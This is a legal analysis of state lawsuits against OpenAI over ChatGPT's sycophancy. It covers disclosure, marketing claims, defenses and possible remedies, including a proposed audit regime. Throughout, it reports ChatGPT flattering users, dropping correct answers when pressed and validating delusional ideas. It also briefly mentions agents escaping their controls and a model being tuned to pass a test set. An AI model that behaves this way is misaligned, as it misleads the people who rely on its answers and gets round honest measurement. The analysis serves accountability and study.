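The answer is weaker for people who don't follow AI news. Suppose a mother in Des Moines installs ChatGPT for her 15-year-old in May 2026. OpenAI's longer account of the failure is a year old by then and explains it through reward signals and A/B tests. Setting up the app doesn't lead her to it. She is more likely to look at OpenAI's page for parents, which contains the line "Built with safety in mind". Florida's lawyers answered that line with "Not so", according to Route Fifty.

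A blog post that customers have to go looking for is at least as easy to miss as the fine print the FTC rejected in the grocery case. OpenAI can also reach people inside the app, where it already shows break reminders. Brooks's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that the company distributed ChatGPT "without a single warning to consumers".

In their December 2025 letter, the Iowa Attorney General and her colleagues asked for a warning that stays on the screen. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the letter and working to help ChatGPT recognize signs of distress, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Recognizing distress may well protect people, but it isn't a warning that the chatbot tends to agree with them.

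Brooks's lawyers overstate the point, because OpenAI does put one warning where everyone can see it. A line beneath ChatGPT's text box tells users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. (Florida complains that the advertisements leave this out.)

The warning is true but could still mislead by omission. Readers will probably picture random errors, such as a wrong date or an invented book. Sycophantic errors favor what users already believe, so they are the errors users are least likely to check. Users who do check may simply ask ChatGPT whether it is sure, as Brooks did.

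OpenAI's posts about the April update could mislead in a similar way. The company announced that it had restored a "more balanced" GPT-4o, and a reader might reasonably have concluded that the problem was over. The 14.5% rate of sycophancy that OpenAI measured in August suggests it wasn't. The test prompts were meant to bring out sycophancy, though, so the figure doesn't show how often the problem arose in ordinary use. OpenAI can also reply that it promised further work in the same posts and so didn't claim to have solved the problem.

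The strength of a concealment claim depends on when a customer used ChatGPT. Before April 2025, OpenAI told customers almost nothing about ChatGPT's sycophancy, but there is little public proof of how much it knew. Afterward it clearly knew, but it had also acknowledged the problem publicly.

The states' case may be strongest for August 2025 to February 2026, when OpenAI offered paying subscribers both GPT-4o and a replacement that scored less than half as high for sycophancy on OpenAI's own test. If the menu where subscribers picked GPT-4o carried no warning, the omission is fairly simple, because OpenAI knew how the two models compared and didn't tell subscribers when they were choosing.

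### Which marketing claims a court could test

The states would have a much easier case if they could show that OpenAI made a false statement, because in several of the eight states they wouldn't have to prove why it stayed silent. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting a façade of safety. But most of the quoted marketing is either too vague to test or has little to do with agreeableness.

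| Statement | Can a court test it? | Would sycophancy make it false? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Barely. It describes the company's values, so it is mostly puffery unless OpenAI didn't hold them | Not by itself |
| "Built with safety in mind" | Mostly puffery, though a promise to parents invites a stricter reading | Only if OpenAI ignored the risk to teenagers |
| "[H]elps keep teens safe by default" | Partly. A tester can open a teenager's account and see which protections are on | Perhaps, if the protections leave validation of dangerous ideas untouched |
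| "[T]rustworthy and reliable" | Vague alone, firmer next to an advertisement for a particular task | Yes, if ChatGPT changes correct answers to please the user |
| "[T]eam of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | The image is puffery, but "Ph.D. level" invites comparison with exam results | Weakly. Experts can flatter clients too |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Yes, by repeating the test | No |
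| Memory makes ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat" | Partly, by comparing answers with memory on and off | Yes, if memory makes the answers more agreeable and less useful |
| A warmer GPT-5 showed "no rise in sycophancy" in internal tests | Yes, from OpenAI's records | Yes, if the tests showed a rise |

Advertisements can give a word like "reliable" a specific meaning. Florida describes a 2026 campaign, "Generations of Farming", in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnoses crop problems. Suppose a farmer who has seen the campaign is sure his yellowing corn needs water, but it actually has a fungus. ChatGPT first tells him about the fungus, then agrees with him after he objects twice. The campaign would have given him a wrong idea of how ChatGPT performs a task it advertised.

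Florida relies instead on general evidence of error, including an international study in which AI assistants got about 45% of questions about the news wrong in some way. That may help prove that ChatGPT is unreliable, but not that it is sycophantic, because a chatbot can get the news wrong for other reasons.

The memory claim is more useful for this part of the case because OpenAI has acknowledged that memory can make sycophancy worse. Florida notes that OpenAI has since changed its description of memory, which it now says makes responses "more relevant and personalized". The company may have had unrelated reasons for the change, but the new wording is easier to defend because a flattering answer can be both relevant and personalized.

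Only the last statement in the table is about sycophancy. OpenAI made it on X in August 2025, when it gave GPT-5 a friendlier tone and small touches such as "Good question". Nothing public suggests that the statement was false, and the states aren't known to dispute it. But it is definite, and OpenAI addressed it to ordinary users and has the records that would confirm or refute it.

In its reply to the October suits, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, OpenAI called its parental controls "industry-leading." That claim is closer to puffery. A court could compare the controls with those of OpenAI's rivals, but customers have learned to ignore such boasts.

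### How users reacted when GPT-4o went away

The protests that brought GPT-4o back began almost as soon as GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. During a question session on Reddit the next day, one user told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Some users wanted GPT-4o back because they missed a companion, while others had used it to write fiction or disliked GPT-5's shorter replies and tighter message limits. Only those who missed a companion were clearly attached to the model's manner.

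Altman gave the best evidence that some people wanted ChatGPT's agreement for its own sake. That August, he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that users had asked for the more flattering ChatGPT back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. His account is second-hand, and he gave no numbers.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep it. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that understates its popularity because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty were a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

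Sources differ on why OpenAI retired it. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, says the company specifically cited the sycophancy problem. That would be a valuable admission for the states, but the article gives no source. OpenAI's announcement attributed the decision to low use and improvements in its newer models.

Users had reacted very differently in April 2025, when they mocked the flattering update until OpenAI withdrew it. The two reactions are compatible, because people who laugh at a chatbot for calling a silly business idea genius may still enjoy subtler flattery, such as being told they were right to quarrel with their sister.

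### What the protests say about materiality

OpenAI can argue that the protests show a warning about ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users would have changed nothing. By August 2025, GPT-4o's flattery had been in the news for more than three months, so the people who demanded the model back could easily have known about it and still wanted the model.

The states can draw the opposite conclusion from the same protests, because a fact can be material by attracting buyers. OpenAI put GPT-4o behind a subscription and some people paid for it. This resembles the higher price that the FTC accepts as evidence of materiality, but not quite, because the subscription included many other features and OpenAI charged nothing extra for GPT-4o.

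Neither argument distinguishes liking a trait from knowing what it is. A woman might pay for ChatGPT because it praises her novel, and value the praise as a judgment on the book. If she learned that ChatGPT would have praised a much worse book, the praise would lose most of its value to her, and she might cancel or hire an editor. A night-shift worker who chats with it for company on his way home may not care whether it would agree with anyone else. Both might have signed the petition, but the undisclosed fact is material only to the woman.

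The protesters are also a poor sample of ChatGPT's customers. Most customers never asked for GPT-4o back, and many use ChatGPT for practical questions. A user who asks about a medical symptom, a financial decision or a legal problem has an obvious reason to care if the system favors approval over accuracy, as theinnovationattorney argues. The FTC presumes that facts about health are material, and according to Florida, OpenAI has encouraged people on social media to trust ChatGPT in managing their healthcare.

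Materiality also covers customers who would have kept ChatGPT but used it more carefully. The farmer might keep his subscription but take a leaf to the county extension office before he waters the field. The states have the better argument on this point, but they will need evidence from ordinary users, which the protests can't provide.

### The records that would settle it

The states may be able to use records from the June 2026 subpoena, which theinnovationattorney attributes to a coalition of 42 attorneys general. The subpoena covers advertising, retention and internal policies for the models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

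- Test results for each version of GPT-4o, with the dates and the names of the people who saw them, would show whether OpenAI knew more than it published. The results from before April 2025 matter most, because so little is public about that period.
- Proposals to warn users inside the app, and the reasons for rejecting them, could settle both questions at once. A manager who rejected a warning for fear of losing subscribers must have expected customers to care.
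- Cancellation records from August 2025 would show how many subscribers left when GPT-4o disappeared, what reasons they gave and how many returned with it. Comments about warmth or writing style would help the states less than comments about being believed or supported.
- Experiments in which OpenAI varied ChatGPT's personality, or showed some users a notice, would be better evidence than the protests, because they would cover people who never complained.

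If OpenAI never tested a warning, either side could commission an experiment to do so. Researchers would show half of a large group a sign-up page with a plain notice that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users, and the other half the same page without the notice. They would let everyone use the chatbot and record who subscribed and who checked a wrong but agreeable answer against another source. If the two groups behaved alike, OpenAI could fairly say the notice made no difference. If the warned group checked more often, the states would have good evidence of materiality, even if everyone in that group subscribed.

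## The defenses, and how courts have ruled on similar ones

The strength of OpenAI's defenses depends on what a state challenges. If the state challenges something the company told the public, such as an assurance that ChatGPT is safe, most of the likely defenses are weak. If it challenges the way ChatGPT talks, OpenAI can argue that the state is trying to control speech, and courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's words count as speech. The sycophancy claim is more vulnerable to that argument than the main safety charge because it depends more on ChatGPT's own words.

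This account of the defenses in the eight cases is partly a forecast. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will use arguments Meta made in similar suits over Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI has already made some of the same arguments against private plaintiffs.

### Where the cases stand

By early December 2026, the press had reported no motion to dismiss, no attempt to move a case to federal court and no ruling in any of the eight cases. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to move the case to federal court. If the states served OpenAI promptly, that period ended in November. OpenAI may have let the deadline pass, or it may have filed something that the press did not report.

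OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, arguing that the suit raised a question of federal law because the complaint refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting children's data, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). OpenAI had few other routes. Federal courts can usually hear disputes between citizens of different states, but that rule doesn't apply when a state is the plaintiff.

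Florida replied that it was suing only under Florida law, and that the alleged COPPA violations were one of several theories behind its consumer protection claim. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" in its motion, and accused the company of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). In September, the federal court ruled that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The eight states also accuse OpenAI of mishandling children's data, so the company could try the same argument against them. The Florida ruling wouldn't bind a federal judge in Iowa or Kansas, but it makes the argument less likely to succeed.

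On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. The motion also covers ChatGPT's first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations. By early December, the press had reported no hearing or decision on the motion.

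Another court may rule on the main legal questions first. Bernard and Hendrix note that California's courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who allegedly used ChatGPT.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

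The First Amendment stops the government, including state attorneys general, from punishing most speech. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's replies are speech and that penalizing them for agreeing too much would punish the expression of an opinion.

The closest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long romantic conversations with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds, and in May 2025 she mostly refused. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

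Conway found only that the company hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech. She didn't rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company was free to try again with more evidence. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. That could help OpenAI, because thousands of people signed petitions to keep GPT-4o and could say that a state was taking away conversations they valued.

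A ruling of this kind decides only whether a complaint is adequate, not whether its allegations are true (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties settled in early 2026. So no higher court reviewed her reasoning, and a state judge in Montana or Nebraska is free to disagree with it.

Conway also accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law, as far as the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. A claim about a missing age check plainly concerns the app. Sycophancy is hard to classify because the alleged defect can be an opinion, as when ChatGPT tells a man he was right to read his girlfriend's messages.

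Courts have long protected publishers from liability for bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the university shooting, saying that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals misuse factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A widow suing over the same shooting responds that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

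The argument that ChatGPT isn't a product does little to help OpenAI against the eight states, because consumer protection statutes cover services too. OpenAI could also make a free speech argument based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as expression. By that reasoning, OpenAI is expressing itself when it decides what personality ChatGPT should have. But Justice Barrett wondered in that case whether a company that hands such choices to an AI is still expressing itself.

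Arguing that ChatGPT's manner is OpenAI's own message would also support Arizona's allegation that the manner was deliberate. If OpenAI instead says that sycophancy was an accident of training, it will struggle to explain what it was trying to express. It could avoid both problems by relying only on its users' right to listen.

The states' best answer is that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale), as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Central Hudson* (1980). This rule clearly covers OpenAI's advertisements. It may also cover ChatGPT's sales pitches, such as telling Allan Brooks that he needed a paid plan to develop his mathematical theory. The rule is much harder to apply to ChatGPT's praise for the theory, unless a court treats the praise as part of the sale.

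In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. OpenAI can argue that the same warnings should stop users from taking ChatGPT's praise as fact. But the journalist was a skeptical professional who checked the answer, while the states are concerned with people like Brooks, who believed what ChatGPT told him.

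### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. If someone posts a lie on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the person who wrote it but not Meta. The protection doesn't cover content that the service created or developed, even in part.

The Section 230 defense looks weak because ChatGPT generates its own replies. Character Technologies didn't rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI that generates new material goes beyond what Section 230 protects, though his remark wasn't a ruling.

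OpenAI could adapt the Section 230 defense to sycophancy by arguing that when ChatGPT agrees with a user's false belief, the falsehood came from the user, not from OpenAI. But the states object to ChatGPT's agreement, which the user didn't write. If Brooks had published his theory on a website that merely hosted it, Section 230 would probably have protected the website, but ChatGPT called the theory revolutionary and helped him develop it. OpenAI has a better argument when ChatGPT only quotes a web page, but the sycophancy claim isn't about those answers.

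Section 230 is weaker still against a claim over a company's own promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman complained that her former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee allegedly promised to have them removed. The profiles stayed up. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had been negligent in leaving them there, but not her claim that it had broken its promise. A state's claim over OpenAI's assurances to parents is similar to her broken-promise claim.

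### Whether federal policy displaces the state suits

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict or when Congress has taken over a subject. Mealey's reports that the federal court in Florida found that "complete preemption" didn't apply, but that rare doctrine concerns which court hears a case. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense before the state judges, and none of them has to follow the federal court on that point.

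OpenAI's difficulty is finding a federal law that overrides state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework to prevent "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations", in a document that Rinkerman quotes. The same sentence includes the phrase "respecting federalism and State rights". Neither the order nor the request is an act of Congress, so neither can override Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act.

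Those efforts are also mostly about laws written for AI, not the general statutes that the eight states are using. The December order did, however, direct the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that force AI models to alter truthful answers. In the sycophancy claim, the states are asking for something close to the opposite, since they object that ChatGPT gives up truthful answers to please users.

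The defense would become stronger if Congress passed a law giving the federal government sole authority to regulate how AI models behave. A court would then have to decide whether a suit over how ChatGPT responds to users was an attempt to regulate the model. A suit over a misleading advertisement would be less likely to conflict with such a law, unless Congress also took away the states' ordinary powers over fraud.

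OpenAI's policy argument is easier to make than its legal one. It responded to California's suit by complaining that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge might sympathize, but treating one company unfairly doesn't mean the state's claims are preempted.

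### The argument that users were already in crisis

OpenAI is likely to argue that people who came to harm after using ChatGPT were already struggling before they used it. It made this argument against Adam Raine's parents in a November 2025 court filing, saying that Adam had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to get help more than 100 times.

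This is a serious defense in a suit by one family, because the parents have to prove that ChatGPT helped cause their son's death, and a jury may find it hard to separate the chatbot's influence from that of a long illness. OpenAI's defense over the university shooting raises a similar problem, because the harm came through a third person's crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. In *Garcia*, though, Conway accepted for the purposes of the complaint that the defendants owed users a duty of care.

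The defense is much weaker against a state's deception claim, which generally doesn't require proof of harm. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, the violation happened when they read its statements, regardless of a troubled child's medical history. Kansas or Idaho could even argue that an existing crisis makes the conduct worse, because their unconscionability rules protect vulnerable customers.

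Causation matters more when a state alleges an unfair practice, because the state must then prove substantial injury. If Iowa argued that ChatGPT's agreeableness made users' delusions worse, OpenAI could reply that people who are becoming delusional seek out long conversations with a chatbot. Brooks had no history of mental illness, which helps the states, but his case alone can't establish how often this happens.

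*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* also predicts that OpenAI will point to the protections it added over the past year. These are relevant to whether ChatGPT is dangerous now, but they don't change whether a statement from 2025 was misleading. A state may also ask why OpenAI told parents the product was safe before adding them.

### Why the target of the claim matters

| Defense | Against a claim about OpenAI's own statements | Against a claim about ChatGPT's manner |
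| --- | --- | --- |
| Free speech | Weak, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising | Serious, because the state wants to change what ChatGPT says |
| Section 230 | Very weak, because OpenAI made the statements | Weak, because ChatGPT wrote the replies |
| Preemption | Weak | Weak now, but a new federal law could strengthen it |
| Users already in crisis | Mostly irrelevant to deception | Important if the state alleges unfairness |

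Florida's motion for an injunction includes both kinds of claim. An order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy would restrict what OpenAI tells customers, and courts issue such orders against many kinds of sellers. An order against first-person language would restrict what ChatGPT says in conversations. It would stop ChatGPT from saying "I think your second paragraph is clearer" even to an adult who knows it is software. OpenAI could argue that this order would suppress a lot of harmless speech to prevent a few people from being misled.

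The states' main charge is about OpenAI's own statements, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*, and so is California's deception charge. The sycophancy claim is harder to base on OpenAI's statements, because its best-supported facts are about how ChatGPT talks. A state that relied on OpenAI's August 2025 statement about sycophancy in GPT-5 would face the fewest legal obstacles but might have no evidence that the statement was false.

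A claim that OpenAI failed to disclose sycophancy falls somewhere between the two. It raises a smaller free speech problem because the state would be challenging the company's silence, and ChatGPT could go on agreeing with people as long as OpenAI told customers. But OpenAI could object that "sycophantic" is a contested judgment about its speech and that a court shouldn't force it to adopt its critics' word. A plain notice such as "ChatGPT often agrees with users who are wrong" would be easier to defend if test results supported it.

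### How the states beat Meta

The eight lawsuits follow a model that has recently worked against Meta. Forty-two attorneys general sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked and had misled the public about the risks. New Mexico sued separately over both the sexual exploitation of children on the platforms and the platforms' design.

Meta used some of the defenses that OpenAI is likely to use. In October 2024, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge hearing most of the states' claims against Meta, ruled that Section 230 barred some claims about Meta's design, including those about infinite scroll and autoplay, which deliver posts and videos that other people made. She let the states pursue their claim that Meta had misled the public about safety, because the statements at issue were Meta's own.

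State courts were sometimes more willing to allow design claims. A Massachusetts trial judge let the state pursue both its design and deception claims against Meta in 2024, and the state's Supreme Judicial Court let them go forward in 2026. In the Massachusetts view, the state was suing over Meta's own conduct, not its users' posts. If state judges are more likely to reason this way, the eight states have good reason to prefer their own courts.

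New Mexico's case against Meta reached a jury first. In March 2026, jurors found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the state's theory was that Meta publicly said its platforms were safe for children while knowing that they weren't. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

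New Mexico proved two things that the eight states will also have to address. The first was that what Meta told the public differed from what children experienced. The state's investigators had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual approaches they received. The second was knowledge, because New Mexico's act covers false or misleading statements that a seller "knowingly" makes. The state's courts accept proof that the seller should have known, a standard close to Idaho's. Jurors saw internal company messages and heard from former employees who had raised concerns.

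The verdict also helps the states with claims about free users. People don't pay to use Facebook or Instagram, but the New Mexico jury still found violations of a law about selling goods and services. Iowa's law is worded differently, so the verdict doesn't settle what "sale" means there, but Iowa's attorney general can cite it as an example.

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a private plaintiff won a jury trial in Los Angeles against Meta and YouTube, which she had sued for negligence over the addictive design of their platforms. She was suing over her own injuries, so she had to prove that the design had harmed her. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the state's total to $942 million.

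The same month, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion. According to Levy, the settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The settlement gives the eight states bargaining power because OpenAI can see what a long fight might cost, but it is not a legal precedent, since a company can settle to avoid risk without a court deciding that the states were right.

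### Where the comparison with Meta fails

A chatbot company has a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta but may have a stronger free speech defense. Meta could blame other people for the content that harmed children, and OpenAI can't easily do that with text its own model wrote. The free speech defense may be stronger because objecting to sycophancy, unlike objecting to infinite scroll, requires a state to judge the content of ChatGPT's answers, since an answer is sycophantic only if the user deserved a different one.

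The states will also find it harder to prove a general practice. ChatGPT's agreeableness varies from one conversation to the next, whereas infinite scroll works much the same way for everyone who opens Instagram. State investigators could copy New Mexico's method by posing as customers, but they would have to run thousands of conversations to show a pattern.

New Mexico also had an easier harm to explain. Few jurors need persuading that an adult shouldn't send sexual messages to a child, or that a parent would want to know about it. Sycophancy is harder to present as a harm because users often welcome agreement, and it is sometimes correct. The states' allegations about suicide and dangerous medical advice are much closer to the New Mexico case.

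The evidence of concealment is different too. In their suits against Meta, the states contrasted the low rates of harmful content in the company's public reports with much higher rates in its internal surveys. No such gap is public yet for sycophancy, because OpenAI itself published the best-known damaging figures.

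## What a court could order

If Arizona won only on its claim that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's sycophancy, the obvious remedy would be disclosure. Zweifel-Keegan lists this count as deception by omission, for concealing "dark patterns" that make users dependent, such as sycophancy and humanlike design. Arizona could more easily justify an order to change ChatGPT's behavior under a separate unfairness count, which alleges that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product.

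### What the states are asking for

The Next Web's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT harms children* (2026) reports that the states want orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. Civil penalties punish the company, and damages compensate people for their losses. Some states also want restitution, which returns customers' money. Walker's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI and demand changes to ChatGPT* (2026) and Stan report that the details vary.

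| State | Penalty sought per violation | Other requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arkansas | $10,000 | A pause on testing advanced models |
| Idaho | $5,000 | No testing of advanced models outside secure environments; reports when AI agents escape their controls |
| Iowa | Up to $40,000 | Repayment of harmed consumers; deletion of residents' data; no new tests of advanced models until outsiders verify the safeguards |
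| Nebraska | $50,000, under its law on online services for children | Enforcement of that law's duties on age checks, parental controls and harmful features |

Iowa is also seeking enhanced penalties for harm to older residents. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state, in its petition, accuses OpenAI of targeting seniors, partly through events that teach them to use AI.

Restitution for sycophancy would be hard to calculate. Suppose an Iowan paid $20 a month for a year because ChatGPT praised her novel. If she would never have subscribed knowing how freely it praises, she has a case for the full $240. If she also used it for work, she may have lost only what she paid for honest criticism, which OpenAI didn't price separately. Someone who used the free version has no payment to recover.

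Iowa's request that OpenAI delete data is easier to connect to sycophancy. If false sympathy led people to reveal private details, deleting those details would take away some of what OpenAI gained. But Iowa wants OpenAI to delete everything it collected from residents before a ruling, including spreadsheets and recipes unrelated to flattery.

The request to restrict self-improving models has the weakest connection to the sycophancy claim. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to limit such models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. Sycophancy is a small example of misalignment, since training on what people like can produce a model that doesn't serve them well. But Arizona puts its allegations about rogue agents in a different count, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint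 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks a separate injunction based on the cyberattack on Hugging Face. Courts generally fit an order to the violation proved, so proof that ChatGPT flatters users wouldn't justify stopping research on self-improving models.

### How large a penalty Arizona could seek

Arizona's maximum penalty is $10,000 for each willful violation, so the total depends mostly on what counts as one violation. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that OpenAI made five misleading statements, that one million Arizonans each had 200 conversations with ChatGPT during the relevant period, that 1% of those conversations included a sycophantic answer, and that 10,000 subscribers chose GPT-4o after August 2025 without seeing a warning.

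| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each misleading statement, however many people saw it | 5 | $50,000 |
| Each subscriber who chose GPT-4o without a warning | 10,000 | $100 million |
| Each user | 1 million | $10 billion |
| Each conversation with a sycophantic answer | 2 million | $20 billion |
| Each conversation of any kind | 200 million | $2 trillion |

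The highest total is 40 million times the lowest and more than twice the valuation of OpenAI that Florida gives in its complaint. A judge is unlikely to impose it. The $10,000 is a maximum, and OpenAI could argue that a penalty so disproportionate to the harm violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The lowest total, $50,000, would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size.

Counting subscribers who chose GPT-4o fits the sycophancy claim best, because OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its replacement and those subscribers chose it without that information. Counting statements fits poorly, because Arizona's sycophancy claim is about what OpenAI failed to disclose. Counting sycophantic conversations would require the state to estimate how many there were, and the two sides would dispute the borderline cases.

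How a state counts violations can matter more than its maximum penalty per violation. Iowa's maximum is four times Arizona's, but under Iowa's rule on repeated conduct, five separate misleading practices might cost OpenAI no more than $200,000, before any enhanced penalties. At Arizona's maximum, the penalties for the violations that the New Mexico jury found against Meta would have totaled at least $750 million.

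Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said that OpenAI and Altman could owe "potentially up to billions of dollars", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. That is possible if a court counts violations by user or by conversation. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) argues that lawyers should now consider how an OpenAI bankruptcy would work. The blog counts about 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company, plus 29 over copyright. The number of suits gives OpenAI a reason to settle some of them, but it doesn't show how much the company would lose on any one.

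### Ordering a warning

A judge could order OpenAI to tell users that ChatGPT often agrees with people who are wrong. This would directly address the omission claim without requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds. Attorneys general had already asked for a permanent on-screen warning in a December 2025 letter, which came from 42 states and territories according to *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025).

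But people soon stop noticing a permanent warning, and it would have done little for Allan Brooks, who already had doubts and needed a more reliable way to resolve them. A better order might require a notice when a user asks "Are you sure?" or "Is this real?", with a button that sends the question to a new conversation without the earlier messages or any stored memory. Brooks did much the same thing when he asked Gemini. Nobody has shown that such a button would help most users, and a new conversation can be sycophantic too, but OpenAI could test the idea within weeks.

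A warning could also make people distrust ChatGPT in general, and a user might then dismiss a correct answer about a drug interaction as flattery. OpenAI should therefore have to measure whether the warning helps users catch more wrong answers without leading them to reject more correct ones.

### Restricting the marketing

An order about marketing would be the easiest to enforce, because anyone can read an advertisement. Florida has asked its court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC. An order about sycophancy could name particular claims, such as "trustworthy and reliable", and allow them only if OpenAI has tested whether ChatGPT keeps to correct answers under pressure. It could also require OpenAI to keep the results, so a state could check future claims like the company's August 2025 statement that a warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than before.

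This order would raise few free speech problems if the state had first proved the claims were misleading. But it might change almost nothing for users, because OpenAI could drop the word "reliable" from its advertisements and leave ChatGPT as it is. People who already use ChatGPT every day are also unlikely to rely on advertisements.

### Requiring a less sycophantic ChatGPT

An order to reduce sycophancy would help users the most if it worked, but it is the hardest to write and to defend. A judge can't simply tell OpenAI to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so the text has to make clear what the company must do.

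| Part | A possible term | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | ChatGPT drops a verifiably correct answer after a user objects without giving new evidence | It leaves flattery and one-sided personal advice untouched |
| Test set | Secret questions, replaced regularly, asked in the consumer app in both short and long conversations | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do well on this kind of question and nothing else |
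| Threshold | ChatGPT gives in to no more than 10% of mistaken users and accepts at least 95% of valid corrections | The numbers are too easy, or no existing model can meet them |
| Auditor | An outside tester whom the court approves and OpenAI pays, with people checking a sample of the grades | An automated grader mistakes politeness for agreement |
| New models | Tests before a model becomes the default, and again every month | OpenAI changes the model or its instructions between tests |

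A threshold makes sense only for a particular test. None of the four commercial models in Tang and colleagues' 25-turn test of false beliefs would come close to meeting a 10% limit, but the same limit might be easy to meet in a conversation with a single mild objection.

The auditor also needs to test enough conversations. If ChatGPT gives in to 9% of mistaken users in a test of 500 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6.5% to 11.5%. The order should specify how many conversations to run and whether a result this close to the limit counts as a pass.

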